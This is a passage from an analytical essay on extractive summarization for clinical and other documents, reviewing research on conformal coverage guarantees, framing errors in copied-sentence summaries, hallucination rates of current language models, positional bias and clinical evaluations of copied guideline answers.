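Most published results use β = 0.8, and this link does not hold at that value. An extract from a record with ten important sentences can omit the penicillin allergy, keep the other nine and count as a success. If the model always gives allergies low scores, the allergy could be missing from every such extract without violating the guarantee.

There is some reason to expect such low scores. Kuwahara and colleagues used a prompt that scores each sentence by how well it fits the text's overall message, with the lowest scores reserved for trivial or only remotely related information. In notes about a broken hip, an allergy may seem only remotely related. A mandatory allergy field would put it in the output regardless of its score.

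The theorem also doesn't limit how many important sentences a single extract can lose. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, up to a fifth of extracts may lose all of their important sentences, and the rest may each lose up to a fifth of theirs. The average loss could therefore be as high as 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), although the losses in the experiments were smaller.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested an adaptation of the method on five sets of medical and biomedical documents. They aimed to find the important source sentences that a freely written summary had left out, missing no more than 15% of them on average, with 95% confidence. To meet that target when selecting by importance alone, the software had to show reviewers 57% to 81% of the source. For the set of hospital records, it had to show 76%, although clinicians who annotated a sample of those records marked about a third of the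 sentences as important.

The results were least encouraging for a set of discharge records averaging 358 sentences each. The software showed reviewers an average of 262 of these sentences and met its target, but in 93% of the records it still failed to show at least one important omission. Software can miss a small share of sentences on average and still miss at least one in almost every long record, and one missed sentence can be enough to harm a patient.

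CARE itself requires less reading because it also estimates which sentences the summary already covers. It uses the guarantee to flag possible omissions for a clinician and doesn't change the summary. In a trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, clinicians working without help noticed 50.4% of the omissions. With CARE, the software's flags and the clinicians' own searches together caught 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. The trial measured which omissions were brought to the clinicians' attention, but no clinician scored the corrected summaries.

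### Who decides what is important

The probability refers to sentences that someone labelled as important. In the earnings calls, experts chose these sentences. In the doctor-patient dialogues studied by Kuwahara and colleagues, GPT-4o mini labelled a sentence as important if its information appeared in an existing summary of the conversation. If that summary left out an allergy, GPT-4o mini would label the sentence mentioning it as unimportant, and an extract could omit the allergy and still count as complete.

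Kuwahara and colleagues accept that such labels would not fully match an expert's preferences, but argue that they are adequate for testing whether the mathematics works. That is fair, since the theorem holds for any labels, but it also means that a successful test does not show whether the labels capture what matters to a patient. The researchers suggest that users label their own calibration documents, because a doctor and an administrator may want different things from the same notes.

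Doctors may also disagree about which omissions are important. Bedi and colleagues set their thresholds using labels from GPT-5 and checked the results against two clinicians' labels. On 15 doctor-patient dialogues, the software missed 6.7% of important omissions according to one clinician and 21.0% according to the other, so it met the 15% target for only one of them. The sample is small, but clinicians also disagreed in a larger comparison. In *OmitEHR* (2026), which tests software for detecting omissions in hospital summaries, two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions. At least one considered 141 clinically meaningful, but they agreed on only 71 of those.

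### Weighting sentences by severity

Both extraction methods count a missing allergy the same as a missing diet note if both are labelled "important". Kuwahara and colleagues suggest graded labels as future work, so that an extract would have to keep a given share of the total importance. Suppose nine important sentences each have a weight of 1 and the allergy has a weight of 11. An extract that omits only the allergy keeps 90% of the important sentences but 45% of the weight, so it fails a target of 80% of the weight.

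The proof would still hold after this change, because the retained weight, like the number of retained sentences, can only fall as the threshold rises. But a defensible set of weights is missing. Bedi and colleagues say their system could also use weights, but they left them out because their data contained no clinically validated ones.

Work on other medical tasks has gone further. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) studies a system that questions a patient before making a diagnosis. Its method penalizes missing a severe disease more heavily than missing a mild one, and calculates an upper limit on this weighted loss that holds with a chosen probability. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which studies decisions based on medical images, notes that neither coverage nor average loss directly controls how often severe cases receive a harmful action. Its method adds a penalty for such actions.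 On COVID-19 data, this cut the error rate in severe cases about ninefold but raised the overall loss as measured by the model.

Weighting errors by severity can reduce how much work a model can handle within an error limit. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about medical images and abstains when it is too uncertain. The researchers sorted the questions into three levels of harm and counted errors at the highest level nine times as much as those at the lowest. On one dataset, this roughly halved the share of the weighted workload that the model could handle within a 20% error limit. On another, the share rose slightly. A language model drafted the harm levels, and the researchers reviewed them. The calculation measures what share is attainable but does not guarantee it.

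These three studies show that a guarantee can account for severity, but none involved selecting sentences from a document, so a doctor cannot yet rely on such a guarantee for an extract from a patient's record.

### Patients who differ from the average

A success rate of 90% across all documents can include a much lower rate for some patients. Suppose that extracts succeed for 95% of routine patients and 45% of those with complicated histories, who make up a tenth of the total. The overall rate is 90%, as guaranteed. If the hospital then opens a specialist unit and complicated cases rise to 40%, the overall rate drops to 75%, although the software and its performance on each group are unchanged. The new patients are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, so the theorem no longer applies.

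*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that standard conformal prediction met its overall target on MIMIC-IV, a large collection of American hospital records, but fell short for several clinically important groups. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), Salem, Pontes and colleagues tested a standard method on multiple-choice questions and found that it exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of questions shifted.

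The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately, but then every group needs enough labelled documents. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 5% takes at least 19 documents per group, and a stable result takes many more. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tested this remedy on predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. Calibrating on everyone together left 44% of high-risk groups with too little coverage. Calibrating each group separately raised that share to 71%, partly because the rarest groups had too few examples.

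More elaborate methods do better but have drawbacks. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for each group and let the software fall back on a broader group when the narrow one could not support an answer. On one set of questions, this eliminated the observed violations for two of three models, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22–37 percentage points. An extraction tool that applied the same caution would presumably have to show more text or decline to summarize some records.

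The limit can hold in practice even when the setting changes. Bedi and colleagues applied CARE's omission thresholds from each of their five document sets to the other four, and only one of the 20 transfers exceeded the 15% target, at 15.5%. The thresholds had some margin because the software sets them conservatively, which also means that reviewers read more of the source.

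## Evaluations of summaries made only of copied sentences

A coverage guarantee measures how many important sentences an extract keeps, but not whether they still mean the same thing without the sentences around them. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2023) had people check this by hand in 1,600 summaries made only of copied text. The summaries came from running 16 extraction systems on each of 100 English news articles from a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories. The systems date from 2004 to 2022, so none used a model like those behind today's chatbots. The simplest system copies the article's first three sentences.

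Four annotators worked on the summaries for about three months. Two of them co-wrote the paper, and the others were computer science undergraduates. Two people labelled each summary independently, with a requirement to point to any faulty words, and then discussed their differences. They found at least one problem in 484 summaries (30.3%).

### Broken references and false links

One of the articles is about a plan to clean up Mount Everest. It opens by saying that most climbers who attempt the mountain fail to reach the top. It then says that they leave thousands of pounds of trash behind. The next sentence begins "That's why" and describes an Indian army team's plan to carry at least 4,000 kilograms of waste off the mountain.

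One system copied the opening sentence and the one about the army but skipped the text about trash between them. "That's why" therefore refers to the climbers' failure, as if the army were collecting waste because so few people reach the summit. A second system, which copies parts of sentences, started its summary at "That's why", so the reader never learns the reason. It then put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", so the climbers seem to have died for the cleanup, when they died trying to reach the summit. A third summary began "But they do leave their trash", without explaining who "they" are or what "but" contrasts with.

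Zhang, Wan and Bansal sorted such problems into five types.

| Error | What goes wrong | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reference | A word such as "that" or "he" points to something different from what it pointed to in the article | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete reference | Such a word points to nothing in the summary, or could point to several things | 247 (15.4%) |
| Incorrect discourse link | A word such as "but", or a sentence fragment, connects statements that the article does not connect | 18 (1.1%) |
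| Incomplete discourse link | The statement that a linking word or fragment needs is missing | 171 (10.7%) |
| Otherwise misleading | The selection gives a wrong impression for some other reason | 79 (4.9%) |

The counts add up to more than 484 because some summaries had several types of problem. All five types are framing errors, since every copied word is accurate. An example of the last type comes from a story about a steak-eating contest in which teams of football players and wrestlers lost to a 124-pound mother of four. Both annotators thought one extract could make readers believe the players and wrestlers had won.

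### How the definition changes the count

Researchers who study free generation usually count only content that the source contradicts or fails to support. Of the five types, only incorrect references and incorrect discourse links meet that definition. At most 81 summaries (5.1%) contain either one.

How much better extraction looks than free generation also depends on the definition of error. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite two earlier studies of freely written summaries of articles from the same collection. One found unsupported content in about 30% of the summaries. The other also counted broken references and links between sentences, and found problems in about 42%. Extraction's error rate was therefore about five-sixths lower by the narrow definition (5.1% against 30%), but only a little over a quarter lower by the broad one (30.3% against 42%). These comparisons are rough because the studies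 used different systems and annotators. Still, one would expect this pattern, because copying whole sentences prevents a system from changing a name or a verb but does not preserve the connections between sentences.

The narrow count leaves out some plainly false statements. A CNN story about five newborn sisters mentions early reports that they were the first all-female quintuplets born in the United States, then corrects this with news clippings about a set born in Texas in 1959. One system copied only the words "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". The annotators labelled this false statement an incomplete link, so it is not among the 81.

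The broad count, however, includes many flaws that a reader would notice. Someone who meets a "he" with no name before it knows that something is missing and can open the article. A sentence with an incorrect reference reads smoothly and seems complete, so the reader is likely to miss the error. The 63 incorrect references may therefore do more damage than the 247 incomplete ones.

Annotators disagreed most about which selections were misleading. At least one annotator considered 149 summaries misleading, but both agreed on only 79, and only those 79 were counted as misleading in the total of 484. Counting all 149 would raise the overall rate to at most 34.6%.

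The annotators also read each extract as continuous text. Zhang, Wan and Bansal acknowledge that some people think extracted sentences should be read independently. If a tool shows each passage in its own box, as Yeung's does, readers have less reason to connect "that's why" with the passage above it. But separate boxes would not supply a missing name or correction.

### Why the opening sentences did best

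The system that copies the first three sentences had the fewest problems, with 5 across its 100 summaries. The two worst systems, with 63 and 104, were oracles, which are given a human-written summary of the article and pick the sentences or fragments whose wording overlaps with it most. Researchers use oracles to estimate the best that extraction could do. A product couldn't use one, because it needs a human-written summary of each article in advance.

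News stories usually introduce people and events at the top, and copying the first three sentences together keeps the references and links between them intact. In a few cases, the extract needed a fourth sentence to complete the thought. The two oracles often took sentences from the middle of the article, where writers rely on words like "he" and "that". The worse one also joined fragments of different sentences. Their scoring rewards words that match the human summary and does not penalize including "that's why" when the reason has been left out. Without the oracles, the average falls from 36 problems per 100 summaries to 29.

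Researchers also usually rank extraction systems by how closely their output matches human summaries, so a better rank does not imply fewer of these errors. The newest system in the study scored well on that measure but still had 30 problems in its 100 summaries.

Copying an article's opening reliably avoids broken references but covers the article poorly. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, counted errors by hand in summaries of 150 articles from the same collection. The table shows three of the ten systems they tested.

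| System | Key points omitted | Irrelevant passages included | Facts misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 196 | 329 | 0 |
| Best extraction system (BertSumExt) | 185 | 160 | 0 |
| Best free-generation system (BART) | 115 | 135 | 2 |

None of the four extraction systems misrepresented a fact by this count, which excluded broken references. BART misrepresented two but omitted 70 fewer key points than the best extraction system. Most of the free-generation systems of the time were much worse than BART, and the simplest one misrepresented or invented facts 346 times. Huang, Cui and colleagues concluded that extraction was generally better when the underlying technology was similar. So even in 2020, whether copying was worth its omissions depended heavily on the free-generation model it replaced.

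### Why standard checks miss these errors

Zhang, Wan and Bansal tested how well several existing automatic checks, built for freely written summaries, found the problems in copied ones. They correlated the checks' results with the annotators' counts, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

The FactCC metric scored 0.11. It compares each sentence of the summary with the article, and its developers trained it on sentences from articles as examples of faithful text, so it will almost always rate a copied sentence as faithful. DAE scored 0.05. It examines the grammatical relations between words within a sentence, and copying a whole sentence leaves those relations unchanged. QuestEval, which generates questions from the summary and answers them from the article, can in principle detect that "he" now means someone else, but it scored only 0.17. BERTScore scored highest of the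 existing metrics, at 0.37. It compares numerical representations of words that depend on the surrounding text, so it can detect a change of context.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal designed a metric of their own, ExtEval, which adds up the results of four checks:

1. Software works out which words refer to the same thing, once in the article and once in the summary. If "that" belongs to a different group in each, the reference is incorrect.
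2. If the summary first mentions something with a pronoun or a phrase such as "the man", and the article had introduced it earlier, the reference is incomplete.
3. If a sentence contains a linking word such as "but", "so" or "meanwhile" and the system dropped the neighbouring sentence that the word needs, the link is broken. The same applies to a fragment without the part of the sentence before it.
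4. Another program rates how positive or negative each sentence is. A large difference between the averages for the summary and the article suggests a one-sided selection.

ExtEval reached a correlation of 0.54. The correlation was highest for incomplete links (0.61) and incomplete references (0.48), the errors that readers can most easily see for themselves. It was 0.25 for incorrect references and only 0.14 for misleading selections, which ExtEval checks by comparing tone. A medical or legal extract can easily mislead without any change in tone.

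The score of 0.54 probably overstates how well ExtEval works, because Zhang, Wan and Bansal chose its linking words and pronouns from those frequent in the same 1,600 summaries. When they tested it against expert ratings of four extraction systems from another study, the correlation was only 0.10, compared with 0.13 for BERTScore.

Current language models should be better suited to this task because they can compare a whole summary with its whole source. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) tested how well they detect errors in dialogue summaries, such as events in the wrong order or remarks attributed to the wrong speaker. GPT-5 was good at detecting distorted viewpoints and moderately good at detecting wrong speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at detecting wrong speakers and wrong order, but moderate to bad at detecting most other types of error. The summaries were not extracts, so the results only suggest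 that such models could find a misplaced "that's why" in an extract.

### Repairing an extract

A program can fix some incorrect references by replacing the ambiguous word with the name it stands for. ExtEval flagged 32 references as incorrect, and 28 of these were among the about 60 that annotators had found. For each of the 28, Zhang, Wan and Bansal used a simple program to insert the article's first mention of the right person or thing. This fixed 16, or roughly a quarter of all the incorrect references. Inserting a name means the sentence is no longer an exact copy, so a tool that promises exact copies would have to mark the change, for example with square brackets.

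Adding neighbouring sentences keeps the text verbatim. In the Everest extract, adding only the sentence before "That's why" would add "Thousands of pounds of it" without explaining what "it" is. The software would have to add one more sentence, and the extract would then reproduce the whole opening of the article. Zhang, Wan and Bansal did not test this. It also lengthens the extract, and length is already a problem for extracts with a coverage guarantee. Nor can it supply a correction that appears several pages later.

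### The trade-off between copying and faithfulness

Systems can also copy to varying degrees. *FEQA* (2020) observed that factual errors became more frequent as models departed further from the source's wording. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect by sorting human-written summaries into four groups by how much they copied and training a separate version of BART on each group. Crowd workers then judged whether each version's summaries of 200 articles were faithful. The table gives the results for Gigaword, a collection of news articles and headlines.

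| Words of the summary found in the source | Ratings of "faithful" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 72% |
| 61% | 80% |
| 74% | 87% |
| 87% | 89% |

Copying more made the summaries more faithful, but the gains shrank. Raising the copied share from 50% to 61% added almost eight percentage points to faithfulness, while the last increase in copying was slightly larger and added only two and a half. Even the version that copied most was rated unfaithful about 11% of the time, because a model can combine words from the source into a claim the source does not make.

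Summaries can copy less without becoming less faithful. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human ratings to choose, from the four versions, the faithful summary that copied least, 98% of ratings were "faithful", although only 64% of the words came from the source. They also trained a program to make this choice without human help. At one setting, its summaries copied less than those of an ordinary BART model (68% of words against 76%) and were more faithful (86% against 83%). Two earlier methods for improving faithfulness had mostly worked by making the model copy more.

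The curve does not reflect the main weakness of extraction, the broken links between sentences that Zhang, Wan and Bansal counted. Each summary in these tests was a headline or a single sentence, so it could not contain such breaks. In longer extracts, copying more would still reduce invented facts but might add Everest-type errors.

### How often current models hallucinate

Limiting a model to copied sentences can only prevent hallucinations it would otherwise produce, so the benefit shrinks as models hallucinate less when writing freely. Estimates of the current hallucination rate vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

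Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a public ranking of models. In late 2025 it introduced a harder test with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (word pieces), on subjects that include law, medicine and finance. Vectara instructs each model to summarize using only the passage, without inferring anything, in at most a fifth of the original length. Vectara's own detector checks each summary for hallucinations. The lowest hallucination rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. Rates were higher for long and technical articles.

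The results for newer models were similar. According to CodingFleet (2026), which reproduces Vectara's May 2026 figures, the rate was 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. More capable models did not do better on this test, and a small, cheap one led the first ranking. One possible reason, which Ladhak and colleagues warned about, is that the models with the lowest rates may stay closer to the source's wording. Vectara's figures cannot confirm this, because they include the length of the summaries and how often a model declines to answer, but not how much each model copies.

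Error rates are higher when models are asked for longer answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a Google benchmark, includes a test of whether a supplied document supports the model's answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 74.2% of the time, GPT-5 69.6% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. In a much smaller test, *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers to questions about a set of documents. Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents, hallucinated in 2 of 15 answers, compared with 6 of 15 for ChatGPT.

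Error rates are lower when researchers count individual statements instead of whole answers. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models explore data such as company filings and hospital records, and measured the share of their findings that contained information that could not be derived from the data. The share was zero for most models, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.1%, with 5.0% on company filings. Some of these errors occurred when a database query returned only part of a patient's medication list and models added other drugs that usually go with the diagnosis.

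Older and smaller models are much less reliable. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models on documents, some longer than 32,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, with the best settings for each model, only two models made up answers less than 5% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did so 49.5% of the time, and for most models the rate rose with the length of the text. A hospital or law firm that runs an older or smaller model on its own computers would gain more from extraction than one that uses the best current models.

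All these figures depend on imperfect judges. Vectara's researchers concede in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that both specialized detectors and language models still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. Human judges also make mistakes. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five language models all flagged at least one sentence. These made up 40% of the summaries labelled faithful in one of four collections. An annotator reviewed 78 flagged sentences from the four collections and found 61 unfaithful. Rates of unfaithfulness based on human labels for whole summaries are therefore probably too low.

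The errors that remain can be serious. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives examples from current models' summaries of a research paper. That research paper reports that GPT's summaries came closest to human ones, but GPT's summary of it ranked Claude first. Copying the sentence that states the result would have prevented this error.

On long documents, roughly one in ten free summaries by a leading model contains content that Vectara's detector flags as unsupported. The comparable figure for the old extraction systems is at most 5.1%, but there is no recent figure for free generation to compare with their broader rate of 30.3%. The documents and judges differ too much for a precise comparison, but extraction's advantage on the narrower measure is clearly smaller than it was when 30% of free summaries contained unsupported content.

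### Current models as extractors

A current model might choose sentences better than the 16 systems did, but it must first copy them accurately, and that depends heavily on its instructions. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues told models to quote exactly, and 11 of 14 attached a matching quotation to more than 90% of their claims. GPT-5.4 did so for 98.3%. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) asked models for concerns in the parents' own words, but did not say that the wording had to be exact. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations appeared verbatim in the transcript, or 59.4% if punctuation is ignored, while DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 95.0%. The test used only ten transcripts.

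Slightly older models copied badly when they also had to choose where a passage began and ended. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer questions about long documents and extract supporting passages of any length. Only 11% of the sentences that GPT-4o mini extracted matched the source exactly, although 96% overlapped with it by at least half. Training on about 2,000 artificial documents raised the share of exact copies from 5% to 82% for the small model Mistral Nemo, while pointer selection avoids inexact copying entirely.

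Neither training nor pointers ensure that the model draws on the whole document. All the untrained models that Wright and colleagues tested underused the middle, and GPT-4o mini drew most heavily on the beginning. In three of the four collections, the content of the human-written summaries came evenly from all parts of the documents. In the fourth, a set of legal decisions, it came disproportionately from the end, where a model that relies on the beginning is most likely to miss it.

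Freely written summaries have the same bias. *ARC* (2025) traced summaries of long Canadian legal cases back to the sentences they drew on, and found that models favoured the beginning and end of the cases, while human-written summaries did not. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, found that summaries were less faithful to documents in the middle of the input, and that moving the most important document there made the summaries less faithful. The bias also affects automatic judges, and rearranging the documents changed the accuracy of one based on GPT-4o by up to 7.8 percentage points.

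The size of the effect is less clear. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that only 4–8% of summaries clearly favoured the beginning of a product review or news interview over the middle. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes from earlier work that some models favour the beginning and others the end, and that the preference changes with text length. It also cites evidence that the bias becomes marginal when a search step supplies the passages and some of those at the beginning or end are distracting. Most of the measurements come from GPT-4o and other models from the same period, so they may overstate the problem for the newest models.

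Attempts to remove the bias have had mixed results. Wan and colleagues found that telling a model to focus on a particular part of the input helped moderately, but summarizing the parts separately and merging the results made the summaries less faithful. Wright and colleagues trained models on documents with shuffled sections, so that position no longer indicated importance. This spread the selected passages more evenly for some models, but copying became less exact. For Llama 3.1 8B, 55% of the extracted sentences were exact copies after training on shuffled documents, compared with 78% after training on documents in normal order.

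## Tests of copied answers to clinical questions

Clinicians can usually look up the answer to a ward doctor's question about a guideline, so they can check what a copied answer leaves out and whether the omission matters. In SafeLLM, Ive and colleagues asked several models 646 questions about medical guidelines and compared four ways of extracting the answers.

### Four ways to extract an answer

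Two of the researchers wrote 96 of the questions for guidelines on acute conditions from University College London Hospital (UCLH), which average 746 words. Another 50 concern complications of cancer and its treatment, with guidelines from Somerset NHS Foundation Trust that average 3,153 words. The other 500 concern national guidelines from NICE, which average 5,224 words. GPT-4o mini generated these 500, each with an invented patient, and experts reviewed them. These questions probably fit the guidelines more closely than a real doctor's would, because the model produced each one together with the paragraph that answers it.

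Whatever the strategy, the model begins by picking one guideline from a list. The prompt tells it to take the closest topic if nothing matches, so it cannot report that the hospital has no guideline for the problem. A doctor could then receive accurate sentences about a different condition. The strategies differ in what happens next:

- Copying: the model reproduces the sentences that answer the question.
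- Line selection: the model returns only line numbers (pointer selection).
- Draft, then ground: the model answers from memory, as a junior doctor might. A second call to the model compares this draft with the guideline and copies the sentences that support, extend or correct it. The reader sees only the copied sentences.
- Minimal safe set: the model copies the fewest sentences that answer the question and labels each one as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical.

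Only line selection guarantees the wording.

### Higher recall in longer answers

Ive and colleagues compared each output with a reference answer word by word. Recall in this test is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the output, and precision is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference answer. The table shows results for the UCLH guidelines with GPT-OSS-120B, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers, and for the NICE guidelines with GPT-5-mini.

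| Strategy | UCLH: words | UCLH: precision | UCLH: recall | NICE: words | NICE: precision | NICE: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 45 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 69 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Line selection | 109 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 441 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Draft, then ground | 118 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 193 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Minimal safe set | 45 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 91 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

On the UCLH guidelines, line selection raised recall from 0.83 to 0.94 compared with copying, but the answers grew from 45 to 109 words, while the reference answers averaged 39. On the NICE guidelines, GPT-5-mini's line selections raised recall by only five percentage points over copying. They averaged 441 words, about 16 times the length of the reference answers and possibly more than a busy doctor would read.

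The prompts make it hard to tell why line selection had higher recall. Ive and colleagues describe the strategy as a search for the minimal set of lines, but in the prompt they print, they ask for the maximum number of relevant lines. They also ask for the maximum in the prompt for drafting and grounding, but for as little text as possible in the prompts for copying and for the minimal safe set. In every test, both strategies with a "maximum" prompt had higher word recall than both strategies with a "minimum" prompt. The instruction about length could therefore explain the whole gain. Isolating the effect of line numbers would require testing copying and line selection with the same instruction.

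Plain copying had the highest F1, the score that combines precision and recall, in every comparison of the four approaches, although according to the study's abstract all the others outperformed it. Line selection is better only if omitting a needed line is considerably worse than including an unnecessary one. Ive and colleagues argue that it is when missing information could hurt a patient. That is a good reason to accept 109 words instead of 45, but a weaker reason to accept 441 instead of 69.

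Drafting an answer first worked well on long documents. On the NICE guidelines with Qwen3-235B, drafting first reached a recall of 0.91 in 96 words, while line selection reached 0.85 in 225 words. The researchers suggest that the draft helps the model find evidence that is hard to spot in a long text. But a mistaken draft could lead the model to sentences that seem to confirm it, although the prompt also asks for corrections.

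Another way to handle a long guideline is to run a search first and give the model only the sections closest to the question. On the NICE guidelines, this cut the input from over 5,000 words to about 835, but the share of medical terms that GPT-5-mini's line selections recovered fell from 0.94 to 0.72. Presumably the search had discarded sections that the answer needed, so the model couldn't copy from them. On the Somerset guidelines, however, the same step raised the word recall of line selection from 0.57 to 0.65.

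Scores on the three collections are not comparable. The UCLH reference answers are lines from the guidelines, which suits a system that copies lines. Clinicians wrote the Somerset answers in their own words, so a copied passage can be correct but share few words with them. Counting words also ignores their importance. One reference answer on pericarditis includes the instruction to avoid routine steroids, and an output that omitted "avoid" would reverse that instruction but lose only one word of recall.

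### Clinicians' ratings of 96 answers

Three clinicians who co-wrote the study rated GPT-OSS-120B's answers to the 96 UCLH questions under line selection and under the minimal safe set. They compared the answers with the original guidelines and did not see the reference answers.

| Rating | Line selection | Minimal safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Very relevant | 69.8% | 85.4% |
| Relevant | 26.0% | 8.3% |
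| Irrelevant | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Complete, with nothing unnecessary | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The strategy meant to be safest had 16 major omissions in 96 answers, while line selection had none. The model was told to label safety-critical sentences, but this evidently did not outweigh the instruction to choose the smallest set. This strategy produced the pericarditis answer that left out the stomach-protecting drug. That answer also omitted the advice on gut side effects and the cardiology follow-up. The strategy's answers were concise and stayed on the question, which is probably why they were rated "very relevant" more often than the longer ones.

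Line selection could cause major omissions even though none appeared in the 96 answers. If it caused them in 3% of answers, a sample of 96 would have about a one in 20 chance of containing none. At that rate, a hospital whose staff ask hundreds of questions a week would get several answers with major omissions each week.

The rating scheme may also have hidden some omissions. Each answer received only one label for completeness, even if it both added and omitted something. Line selection produced four irrelevant answers, which presumably left out what the doctor needed to know, but none of them counted as a major omission.

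Deciding whether an omission is minor takes judgment. One question was when it is safe to discharge a patient with ureteric colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone on its way to the bladder. The copied answer listed several conditions, including that the stone is likely to pass on its own, but left out the stone's size and position, for which the doctor would need a separate table in the guideline. The researchers considered this minor because the doctor could easily clarify it, but the doctor would have to know that the table exists. The study did not cover tables and flowcharts, which are common in guidelines and often contain the thresholds and doses.

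The raters had a stake in the result, and one had helped to create the UCLH questions. On a shared set of 12 questions, all three agreed on completeness for six and on relevance for three. Their disagreements were mostly between neighbouring categories, such as "just right" and "minor addition". The gap between 0 and 16 major omissions is too large for such disagreements to explain, but the smaller gaps in the table are less certain.

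### Seven recruited doctors

In *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025), seven doctors from outside the research team, six of them from a neurosurgery department, tested an earlier version of line selection in a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Each doctor looked up answers in UCLH guidelines by hand, then compared them with the chatbot's.

In 39 ratings of answers to the researchers' prepared questions, the doctors reported one major omission and one major addition, and they rated completeness as satisfactory 82% of the time. The doctors then asked their own questions about an imagined patient. Of 16 rated answers, one had a major omission, one was irrelevant, and 69% were satisfactorily complete. These samples are small, but a drop is unsurprising, because people who prepare test questions have the guideline in front of them and tend to use its terms. The researchers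 recommend teaching doctors to phrase questions in line with the guidelines, which would leave doctors to compensate for the tool's weakness.

Automatic scoring had found no omissions, with recall of relevant lines at 1.00 for all six guidelines. Precision averaged 0.43 and fell to 0.10 for the guideline on hot, swollen joints, even though this prompt asked for the minimum. The researchers made five requests per question in the automatic test but only one in the hospital, where the connection was poor. They expect that combining several responses would reduce major errors.

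The chatbot took 34 seconds to answer three questions, compared with 90 seconds for a search by hand. The 34 seconds include typing and waiting but not reading the answer or checking it against the guideline, so the real saving is smaller.

An example prompt in the paper shows an error that can occur only when a model answers with line numbers. The prompt asks for the definition of a hypertensive emergency. Line 0 of the guideline defines it as severe high blood pressure with new or worsening organ damage, and line 1 defines hypertensive urgency, which has no organ damage. The paper gives the response as "1". This may be only a slip in the paper, since its examples are paraphrases and someone may have counted from one. But a model that made the same mistake on a ward would show the doctor the definition of the wrong condition, and a check for exact wording would accept it because the text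 does appear in the guideline.

### Answers copied from patient records

Selecting text from a patient's record is harder than selecting it from a guideline, because records aren't written to answer questions. ArchEHR-QA, a contest run by researchers at the US National Library of Medicine, pairs realistic questions from patients with excerpts from hospital notes. Annotators marked every sentence of a note as essential, supplementary or not relevant (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025, *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*). A system had to answer in at most 75 words and cite by number the sentences it relied on.

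Kovács and colleagues, who competed as KR Labs, built a template system that cited 56.8% of the essential sentences, meaning those an answer had to cite (recall). Of all the sentences it cited, 48.1% were essential (precision).

Those figures come from a preliminary answer key. After the organisers settled their annotators' differences over which sentences mattered, Soni and colleagues rescored the same outputs against the revised key. KR Labs' precision fell to 34.3% and its recall rose to 66.4%.

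KR Labs' system selected reasonable sentences from the clinical note, but the answer it built from them listed a healing wound among the reasons for emergency surgery. The website of the contest, ArchEHR-QA, has the full case. A relative asks why surgeons operated on their father and mentions that he then spent a month in hospital. The first of the note's nine sentences contains the reason, a ruptured aneurysm (a burst bulge in an artery). The second describes the operation, and the eighth describes the healing wound.

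Someone worried about a father's recovery might want to know that the wound is healing, so there was some reason to include the eighth sentence. The error came from the words "due to" in the model's heading. A neutral heading such as "From the hospital record" would have made the same three sentences harmless. The contest's factuality score could not detect the error because it depends only on whether the cited sentence numbers match the answer key.

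The heading and the three sentences come to about 80 words, slightly over the limit, so the system had a model shorten them. The rewritten answer loses the heading and the exact wording, but it also corrects a framing error by no longer presenting the wound as a cause. It ends with "See also: |8|", which refers the reader to a sentence without saying what that sentence is about.

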